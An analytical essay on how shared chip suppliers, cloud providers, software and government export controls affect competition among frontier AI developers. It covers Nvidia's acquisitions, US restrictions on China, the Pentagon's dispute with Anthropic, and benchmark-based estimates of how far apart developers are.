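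The worried users pointed to Bright Computing, which Nvidia bought in 2022. They said its software runs more slowly on other companies' chips unless customers do extra work. Nvidia denied this and has promised to keep Slurm open and neutral between suppliers.

Senator Warren argued in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website that this promise need not cover every future feature. Nvidia now also controls the expert support that helps Slurm run well on other chips. Slurm's license lets anyone start an independent version, but it would be hard to staff because, according to daily.dev, Nvidia employs most of the leading Slurm developers.

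Favoritism is harder to aim at one developer through shared software than through chip allocation. Everyone downloads the same public code, so Nvidia couldn't easily use it to slow down Anthropic alone. But Nvidia could neglect the code's support for other companies' chips, which would do the most harm to developers that rely on those chips, as Anthropic does.

### Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about ten days of Nvidia's revenue at the latest quarterly rate. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Huang promised that the site would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that "NVIDIA compute will not be required".

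A site can favor Nvidia's chips without requiring them, for instance by making them the default or testing new models on them first. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) describes a stronger commitment, that the site would not favor Nvidia's hardware over its competitors'. Huang didn't say in his post how long his promise lasts or who could enforce it.

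Nvidia will also be buying out competitors that have a stake in the site's neutrality. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm all invested in Hugging Face's most recent funding round, SiliconANGLE reported, so part of Nvidia's money will go to them.

According to an analyst in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026), Nvidia might want Hugging Face because more competition among models and clouds would push down their prices, and more of the money in AI would then go to Nvidia. On this reasoning, Nvidia gains from helping people who build on free models compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, so self-interest would make it an equalizer. It would gain even more if all the people building on free models ran them on its chips.

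The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to The Next Web's summary of Reuters reporting. The department has also reviewed the SchedMD deal and Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of their chips, 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. In the wider investigation, officials are examining whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors.

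OpenAI and Anthropic sell their main models through their own services and the large clouds, so a biased Hugging Face would hurt them less than it would hurt small developers and rival chip makers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in early December that Huang's brief departure had not stopped the sale. Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve.

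## When governments decide who may buy

Suppliers have commercial reasons to serve every developer, and when they do favor one, outsiders can rarely prove it. Governments, however, exclude buyers openly, and they can act where competition law can't. Akimitsu points out that the most concentrated layers of the supply chain are under foreign or state control, so governments fight over them with export controls and industrial policy.

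### How TSMC lost Huawei as a customer

In 2019 Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple, and provided about 14 percent of its revenue. TSMC made Huawei's phone processors and its first Ascend accelerators. The United States had no obvious authority over a Taiwanese company's sales to a Chinese one, but TSMC's factories used American equipment. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department announced that anyone using American chipmaking tools or software to make Huawei's designs would need a license. TSMC couldn't run its factories without those tools, so it stopped taking Huawei's orders and made its last shipments that September.

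TSMC hardly suffered, because other customers took the capacity, and its revenue in dollars grew by about 31 percent that year. Huawei relied on stockpiled chips and then turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry. In August 2023 it released a phone with a 7-nanometer SMIC processor, which was still less advanced than the 5-nanometer processors TSMC had been making for it in 2020.

A foundry can exclude a customer only if it knows who the customer is. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a newer Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC processor inside. Huawei had apparently got it through another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, which TSMC then stopped supplying. American rules now require foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026 the Commerce Department gave unapproved designers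 fewer ways to avoid that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Which Nvidia chips China could buy

The United States restricted sales of the chips themselves in October 2022 and closed loopholes a year later, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia responded to each rule with a weaker chip that the rule allowed.

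| Chip | How it compares | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Nvidia's leading chips of 2020 and 2022 | Barred from October 2022 |
| A800, H800 | Same arithmetic speed, slower links between chips | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, slightly more memory | Allowed until April 2025, then again from that summer |
| H200 | An H100 with more and faster memory | Barred until January 2026, then possible with a license |
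| Blackwell, Rubin | Newer generations | Barred throughout |

The largest concession was on Nvidia's H200 chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that issues export licenses, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau's head pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But Li found in July that very few of the chips had arrived in China (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

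Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, and then stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave no reason for stopping. By then Beijing was itself blocking much of the supply, having restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

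The figure for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported selling under license that quarter. Nvidia may not have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

### How Chinese developers coped

If access to the same chips keeps developers at a similar level, losing that access should widen the gap between them. Chinese developers have had four years to prevent this and have used several methods.

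DeepSeek's parent company, an investment fund, had stockpiled about 10,000 A100s before the export controls, and DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which was legal until recently. Quartz (2026) reports that some may also have acquired Blackwell chips without licenses through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. That opening appeared in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licenses. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Chinese-owned companies had needed a license since 2023, wherever they were located. The Commerce Department issued a clarification on May 31, 2026.

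The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia. Commerce Department agents suspected it of smuggling, and the Justice Department is now conducting a criminal inquiry into it, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026).

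Chinese developers also bought more from Huawei and trained more efficiently. DeepSeek needed about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final training run. Meta had needed 30.8 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 beat on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Much of the reduction came from using only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek still had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data, because the H800's links are slow. Competitors with more chips can also use DeepSeek's methods, because it publishes them.

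The developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training budget. A month later Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

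### What the controls did to the gap

Estimates of the shortage depend on what they count. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it knew of, and China about 15 percent. Patel cited an estimate that China can produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations counted chip production alone. He expected Huawei to produce 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent as much in 2027, because Nvidia was growing much faster.

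Huang disputed Patel's figure and called the amount of computing power in China "enormous." Later in the same conversation, he said that the United States had 100 times as much as anywhere else. Taken literally, that would make China's shortage ten times worse than Patel estimated, though Huang was probably speaking loosely.

Chinese developers therefore have far less computing power than their American competitors, yet their best models have stayed within months of the American ones. To see how both can be true, suppose an American developer has a million accelerators and uses 100,000 of them to train its best model. A Chinese developer with only 100,000 can train an equally large model, but during training it has none left for experiments or paying users, which is roughly what Lin described.

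The experiment has several flaws. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, so the controls had little effect until late 2023, and later effects were slow to appear because companies keep using old chips for years. American companies also had more money to spend, so they would have built more data centers than Chinese companies even without the controls. And the controls restricted Chinese developers' access to chips but not to the other shared inputs. They could still use PyTorch, read American research and train their models on the outputs of American models. The small gap between American and Chinese developers may show that those inputs equalize developers more than chips do, or only that Chinese developers got around the controls.

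The United States has since tried to close one of the largest loopholes in its chip export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to any data center that will rent a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

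The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies operating there are exempt if they report what they ship. Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud could. A Chinese developer that relied on rented Blackwell chips will be affected sooner than one that relied on Huawei, so the next year should be a better test than the last four.

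### The dispute over selling to China

Huang made his case to Patel in April 2026, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of capacity, and that China already has that capacity in abundance. He argued that Chinese 7-nanometer chips are about as good as Hopper, and that China has enough spare electricity to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. He also said that better algorithms matter more than better hardware, and that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese.

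But electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Patel said that Huawei's 910C has between a third and half the performance of an H200. A developer would need 200,000 to 300,000 910Cs to replace 100,000 H200s, and SMIC has to make them without EUV machines. Patel's main reply was that the danger grows with each additional chip, which helps to train a better model or run more copies of it, rather than starting at some threshold that China has already passed. A million automated hackers are worse than a thousand. Anthropic reached this level of capability first, so American companies had time to repair their software before others caught up.

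Huang conceded that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips because they are better, which makes it hard to argue that the chips would make no difference. He made a stronger argument about the longer term, saying that without Nvidia, Chinese developers will write their software for Huawei, Huawei will grow, and China's open models will run best on Chinese hardware wherever people download them. Patel doubted that customers would be locked in for long, because American developers already run their models on several kinds of chip. He added that Tesla and Apple sold plenty of products in China without holding back their Chinese competitors.

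Patel and Huang were partly talking about different periods. Patel has the better argument for a race in which leads last months, because Huawei can't replace the missing chips quickly. Huang may be right about the 2030s, but Beijing's decision to leave H200s in Hong Kong weakens his case, since it suggests that China will build up Huawei whether or not the United States lets Nvidia compete.

### Putting American buyers first

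A government can also leave a buyer in the queue and move it to the back. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defense bill that October. Before exporting an advanced AI chip to China or another country of concern, a seller would have had to certify that:

- American buyers had been offered the chip first,
- no American orders were waiting, and
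- the foreign buyer wasn't getting better terms.

Under Nvidia's first-in, first-out rule, a Chinese company that orders in January gets its chips before an American one that orders in March. The act would have put the American company first. Microsoft supported the act, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. Both buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia opposed the act and said the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Congress left the act out of the final bill that December.

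A milder version took effect a month later. Exporters who want a license for Nvidia's H200 must certify that there is enough supply in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the rule caps sales to China at 50 percent of American sales of the same chip.

Most American developers now want newer chips, so priority for H200s does little for them directly. But H200s and newer chips both need high-bandwidth memory, and four H200s contain about as much of it as three B200s. During a memory shortage, every H200 built for China can therefore delay a newer chip for someone else.

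Huang told Patel that Nvidia already makes sure American developers hear about new technology before anyone else and "have the first chance to buy it." This can still be consistent with a queue that treats all orders alike, if American developers learn about a chip early enough to place the first orders. None of these rules favors one American developer over another, though a small American company that hears late might be no better off than a foreign one.

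### Whether the Pentagon could have cut off Anthropic's suppliers

In early 2026 the US government targeted an American developer, Anthropic, whose contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses by February 27, and it refused a day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes an appeals court's opinion.

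Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. If he had enforced the announcement as written, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Anthropic could have lost nearly all its computing power.

The formal orders were much narrower. On March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems created a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The two laws he relied on deal with what the military and its contractors buy, whereas a company that rents servers to Anthropic is selling to it.

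| Action | What it demanded of a company like Amazon | Could it cut off Anthropic's computing power? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February | No business with Anthropic at all | Yes, if enforced | The government told a court it was no longer at issue |
| Designation under a military procurement law | No use of Anthropic as a subcontractor on covered military work | No | A California judge ruled it illegal in August |
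| Exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law | No Claude in the Pentagon's systems or work | No | An appeals court upheld it in September |

The government confirmed much of this in the California case. The Justice Department said the designation would apply only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular military project, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Contractors could keep using Claude for everything else. According to the legal site Lawfare, when the judge asked at the hearing about the wider boycott, the government's lawyer said it was "no longer in case" but wouldn't say categorically whether it would have been lawful.

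In August the judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The same court had earlier refused to suspend the exclusion and described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That description would hardly fit an order that took away a developer's computers.

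The suppliers seem to have agreed, since Amazon, Google and SpaceX all signed new contracts with Anthropic that spring. By the autumn, the big cloud companies would have found it fairly easy to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon on financial grounds. The Pentagon's joint cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle is worth at most $9 billion to all four combined, while Anthropic owed the first three at least $276.2 billion. The same threat could have done much more damage in February, before Anthropic had made most of those commitments.

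Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that, however the courts rule, the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

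## Whether shared suppliers kept the leads narrow

By late November 2026, Anthropic had the best publicly available model on most general rankings, and OpenAI and Google were roughly two months behind. That lead is shorter than the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo sketched in 2019. Shared suppliers may partly explain why it is so short, but developers also copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and often have the same ideas at about the same time.

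### How far apart the leading developers are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, scored 166, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about six weeks earlier. Anthropic moved ahead on November 9 with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, November).

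OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on GDPx, a test built around valuable work such as chip design and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. Lee found the same weakness in the previous version in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Which developer is ahead therefore depends partly on the kind of work tested.

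*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 points, just below Opus 5.5, which came out in September and scored 177.4. A rough estimate from these scores puts OpenAI about two months behind Anthropic. The gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones.

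Public rankings leave out models that developers haven't released. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes scores for three of them: 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. The September model already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4. Anthropic's Fable models gained about two points a month between June and November. At that pace, the newest internal model was three to four months ahead of anything Anthropic sold.

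OpenAI also had a stronger unreleased model in November, but it has no comparable score. Two developers with similar public scores could therefore be months apart in their unreleased models. The gap between unreleased models matters more for a runaway lead, because a developer can use its best internal model for its own research.

Anthropic's lead in hacking looked wider for a while. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, call it the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. It scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162 the same month. By October, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests, and an average can hide an ability that one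 model has and another lacks.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model on sale first matched the best open model's score. On December 3, the best open model was the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

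The measured gap depends on the date chosen. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. The method also measures how long ago the leader was at Kimi's level, which equals the time Moonshot needs to reach Fable 5.2's level only if both improve at the same pace.

Other estimates range from three to ten months. The table includes figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the British government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests.

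| Who measured | What they compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025 | 4–7 months |
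| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the shorter estimates understate how far behind open models are. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so private tests are probably more reliable.

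The best open models are mostly Chinese, so these figures also partly reflect the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months* gives the average lag since 2023. Kimi's 93 days is less than half that. In October, Kimi scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on one index, 55 to 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). But Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening.

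### A formula for the lead

A simple model shows how large the lead should be if budgets alone determine it. Effective compute is the computing power a developer uses in training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a leader and a follower both increase theirs at the same rate. The follower reaches the leader's present level after:

lag in years = ln(budget ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

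The budget ratio is the leader's spending on computing divided by the follower's, and ln is the natural logarithm. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms don't improve, a follower with a tenth of the budget needs ln 10 ÷ ln 4.5 = 1.53 years, or about 18 months, to reach the leader's current computing power.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms add a sixfold gain in effective compute each year. If all developers share that gain, effective compute grows 27-fold a year and the lag falls to about 8 months. A follower with half the leader's budget would be only 2.5 months behind.

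Shared suppliers affect both parts of the formula. When a chip designer sells a better chip to everyone, growth speeds up and the same budget ratio produces a shorter lag. When it allocates chips fairly, the ratio of computing power stays close to the ratio of budgets.

Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. With the same sixfold annual gain from algorithms, effective compute now grows about 15-fold a year. The table uses these rates from the third row down.

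| Situation | Lag with half the budget | Lag with a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms stand still | 5.5 months | 18 months |
| The same, with a sixfold gain from shared algorithms | 2.5 months | 8 months |
| Current rates | 3 months | 10 months |
| The leader has a secret method that doubles its efficiency | 6 months | 13 months |
| A supplier gives the follower half the chips it could pay for | 6 months | 13 months |
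| Both the secret method and the missing chips | 9 months | 16 months |
| Developers stop sharing algorithms for a year | 6 months | 27 months |

A secret that doubles the leader's efficiency sets the follower back exactly as long as losing half its chips would. Late delivery usually sets it back less. If all of a follower's purchases arrive three months late, it has about 20 percent less computing power than planned, which adds only one month to its lag because its algorithms keep improving in the meantime. The delay adds the full three months if the follower needs the missing chips to start a particular training run.

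The last row depends on how much research slows when computing power is short. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By that rule, a developer with equally good staff but a tenth of the computing power would progress about 35 percent as fast. Its algorithms would improve 1.9-fold a year while the leader's improved sixfold. A follower with little computing power therefore has much more to lose from secrecy than one with plenty.

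AI that speeds up AI research could have a similar effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from an investigation by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's progress is already about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, to a 36-fold gain per year. If only the leader benefits, it would open a lead of about eight months in a year over a rival with the same budget and chips. If everyone benefits, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by about six months instead of ten.

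The formula predicts wider gaps than those measured. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the formula, Zhipu should trail by more than ten months, but its GLM-5.3 trails by six or seven months in cybersecurity, and the best open models have trailed by an average of four months overall. At current rates, a four-month lag implies only a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute. Something other than spending seems to have narrowed the gap, unless the tests overstate these models' abilities.

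The formula also assumes that a shared algorithm helps everyone equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that improves a small training run by 10 percent and makes a very large one four times as efficient. Publishing such a method would widen the gap, since the richer developer would gain more from it.

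### Computing power and know-how

Kaplan's article suggests that know-how has recently mattered more than the size of a training run. According to 机器之心's summary, algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the most expensive ones may have taken more.

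Many companies could do a run of that size. If an H200 does about 400 trillion useful operations per second, 10^26 operations take roughly 69 million chip-hours. If wired together, the 50,000 H200s that SpaceX was offering to new tenants in November could finish in 58 days, which would cost about $350 million at $5 per chip-hour. A well-funded follower could rent the machines, but would find it harder to learn what Anthropic did with them.

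But discovering better algorithms takes computing power too. Epoch AI finds that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, including MiniMax and Zhipu, which can copy a good deal from others. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A supplier that gave one developer more chips would therefore help it discover better algorithms as well as train larger models.

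OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 show how much training methods can matter. Pretraining, the first stage, teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Reinforcement learning then improves the model by trial and error.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
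| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 clearly had the best pretraining but scored lower than o1 and o3, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI had the same suppliers throughout this period, so chips can't explain the ranking. But reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of know-how.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the sources of progress directly. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, far less than the sixfold gain in the formula.

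The study left out reinforcement learning, and its largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so it would have missed methods that work only at scale. Its result still matters for shared supply because developers can all buy the same chips, but each collects and filters much of its data in private.

Researchers also disagree about what caused recent gains. METR attributes 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts that share below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. On that view, much of what looks like the effect of know-how came from computing power that Anthropic bought from Amazon, Google and its other suppliers.

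### Comparing developers

If shared suppliers kept the leads narrow, developers with access to the same chips should end up close together, and a developer that loses access should fall behind. The evidence only partly fits these predictions.

Google's case is probably the best evidence that shared suppliers helped keep AI developers close together. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, so a developer doesn't need Nvidia to reach the frontier. But designing its own chips hasn't put Google ahead. Gemini 4 Argon was the closest it had come to the best models since February. Google's competitors could buy comparable chips from Nvidia, and Anthropic could rent Google's own.

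Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all had plenty of chips, and their results count against a stronger version of the claim, that access to the same hardware brings developers level. Kimi outscored Meta's new Muse Wonder in October, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, although Moonshot is subject to American export controls and Meta isn't. Amazon's Ergo was almost six months behind when it came out on December 1. Musk's xAI built some of the largest Nvidia clusters in the world and now rents much of that capacity to Anthropic. Microsoft is a weaker example, because its contract with OpenAI seems to have restricted its own work until October 2025.

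Anthropic had no data centers of its own and less money than its main rivals. It spent less on computing in 2025 than OpenAI, judging by Epoch AI's comparison, but had the top-ranked model by November 2026. Renting computing power made this possible, because a company that had to build its own chips and data centers could hardly have started. But renting doesn't explain why Anthropic did better than other companies that could rent or buy the same equipment.

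China is the only case in which developers lost access to a shared input. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If developers' budgets differed by the same ratio, the formula would give a lag of about nine months at current rates. The average lag has been seven months, and Kimi's was three. Chinese developers found ways around the controls, so this doesn't prove that chips are unimportant, but it is evidence against the idea that equal access to the best chips is the main thing keeping developers close.

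The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the equalizer claim. Several companies could get good hardware, so no developer gained a wide lead by having hardware that others lacked. Developers used their hardware very differently, though, and shared suppliers did little to reduce those differences.

### Other explanations for narrow leads

At least five other things could have kept the leads short:

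- **Staff moves.** Researchers carry methods in both directions. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, so the richer developers probably gain at least as much talent as they lose.
- **Publication.** A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.
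- **Distillation.** A follower can train its model on the answers of a better one. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability.
- **Open weights.** A newcomer can start from a model that someone else has already trained. SemiAnalysis calls Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier.
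- **Parallel discovery.** Once a developer shows that something is possible, others look for it too. Several had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

Epoch AI, which supplies most of these examples, considers distillation the most important one for followers with little computing power. It guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold gap in computing power, but probably not a tenfold one. This would explain much of the difference between the formula and the measured lags. Distillation works less well for small models. A student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

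A leader can block distillation by not releasing its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But Zhipu had a model with similar hacking ability about five months later. Zhipu presumably couldn't train on Mythos's answers, so it must have found much of the method itself or learned from other models, such as GPT-5.5, which was almost as good.

These explanations are hard to separate from shared supply because they depend on it. A follower that learns how a leader trained its model still needs thousands of accelerators to repeat the work, and a new training run might take three months even with perfect knowledge. Removing either the ideas or the hardware would widen the gap, so it makes little sense to assign each a share of the effect.

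The timing also does little to isolate the effect of shared suppliers, because developers got better chips, published papers, hired from each other and distilled each other's models during the same few years. A more direct test would compare when each developer received a new generation of chips with when it released its next models. If shared chips keep developers level, leads should grow when one developer gets the chips early and shrink once the others get them. Nvidia has the delivery dates but doesn't publish them.

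### Whether suppliers favored one developer

A narrow lead also doesn't show that suppliers were neutral, since a supplier might have favored a follower or failed to help its favorite. The table lists the seven cases.

| Case | Could it favor one developer? | Would it gain? | Did it? | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia dividing scarce chips | Yes, through its queue and its judgment of who is ready | It gained by keeping its customers from becoming too powerful | It favored small clouds in 2023; no proof that it favored a frontier developer | Its reputation, other chips, and the surplus of late 2026 |
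| Nvidia as shareholder and guarantor | Yes, by delivering late or vetting tenants | Mainly in a shortage, or with a large stake | It reportedly steered capacity toward small AI firms | Stakes in several rivals, and antitrust investigations |
| TSMC and other manufacturers | Yes, but mostly by favoring a chip designer | Hardly, since TSMC has no reported stake in a frontier developer | No sign of it, though large early orders got most of the capacity | TSMC's need for many customers |
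| Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes | Yes, through its stake and its share of revenue | Yes, it reserved a supercomputer and scarce capacity for OpenAI | Rivals had other clouds, and Microsoft ran short of capacity |
| Amazon, Google and SpaceX supplying Anthropic | Yes, by keeping capacity for their own models | Possibly Google; less so the others while Anthropic had alternatives | No sign of it; they sold Anthropic more | Rent, long contracts, and Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic |
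| Shared software | Barely, since everyone downloads the same code; expert help is easier to steer | Owners gain more by favoring their own chips | No evidence that anyone did so | Open licenses and developers' private versions |
| Governments | Yes, by law | Their aims were security and political control | The United States cut off Huawei and restricted Chinese buyers; the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's suppliers | Smuggling, foreign data centers, Chinese chips and American courts |
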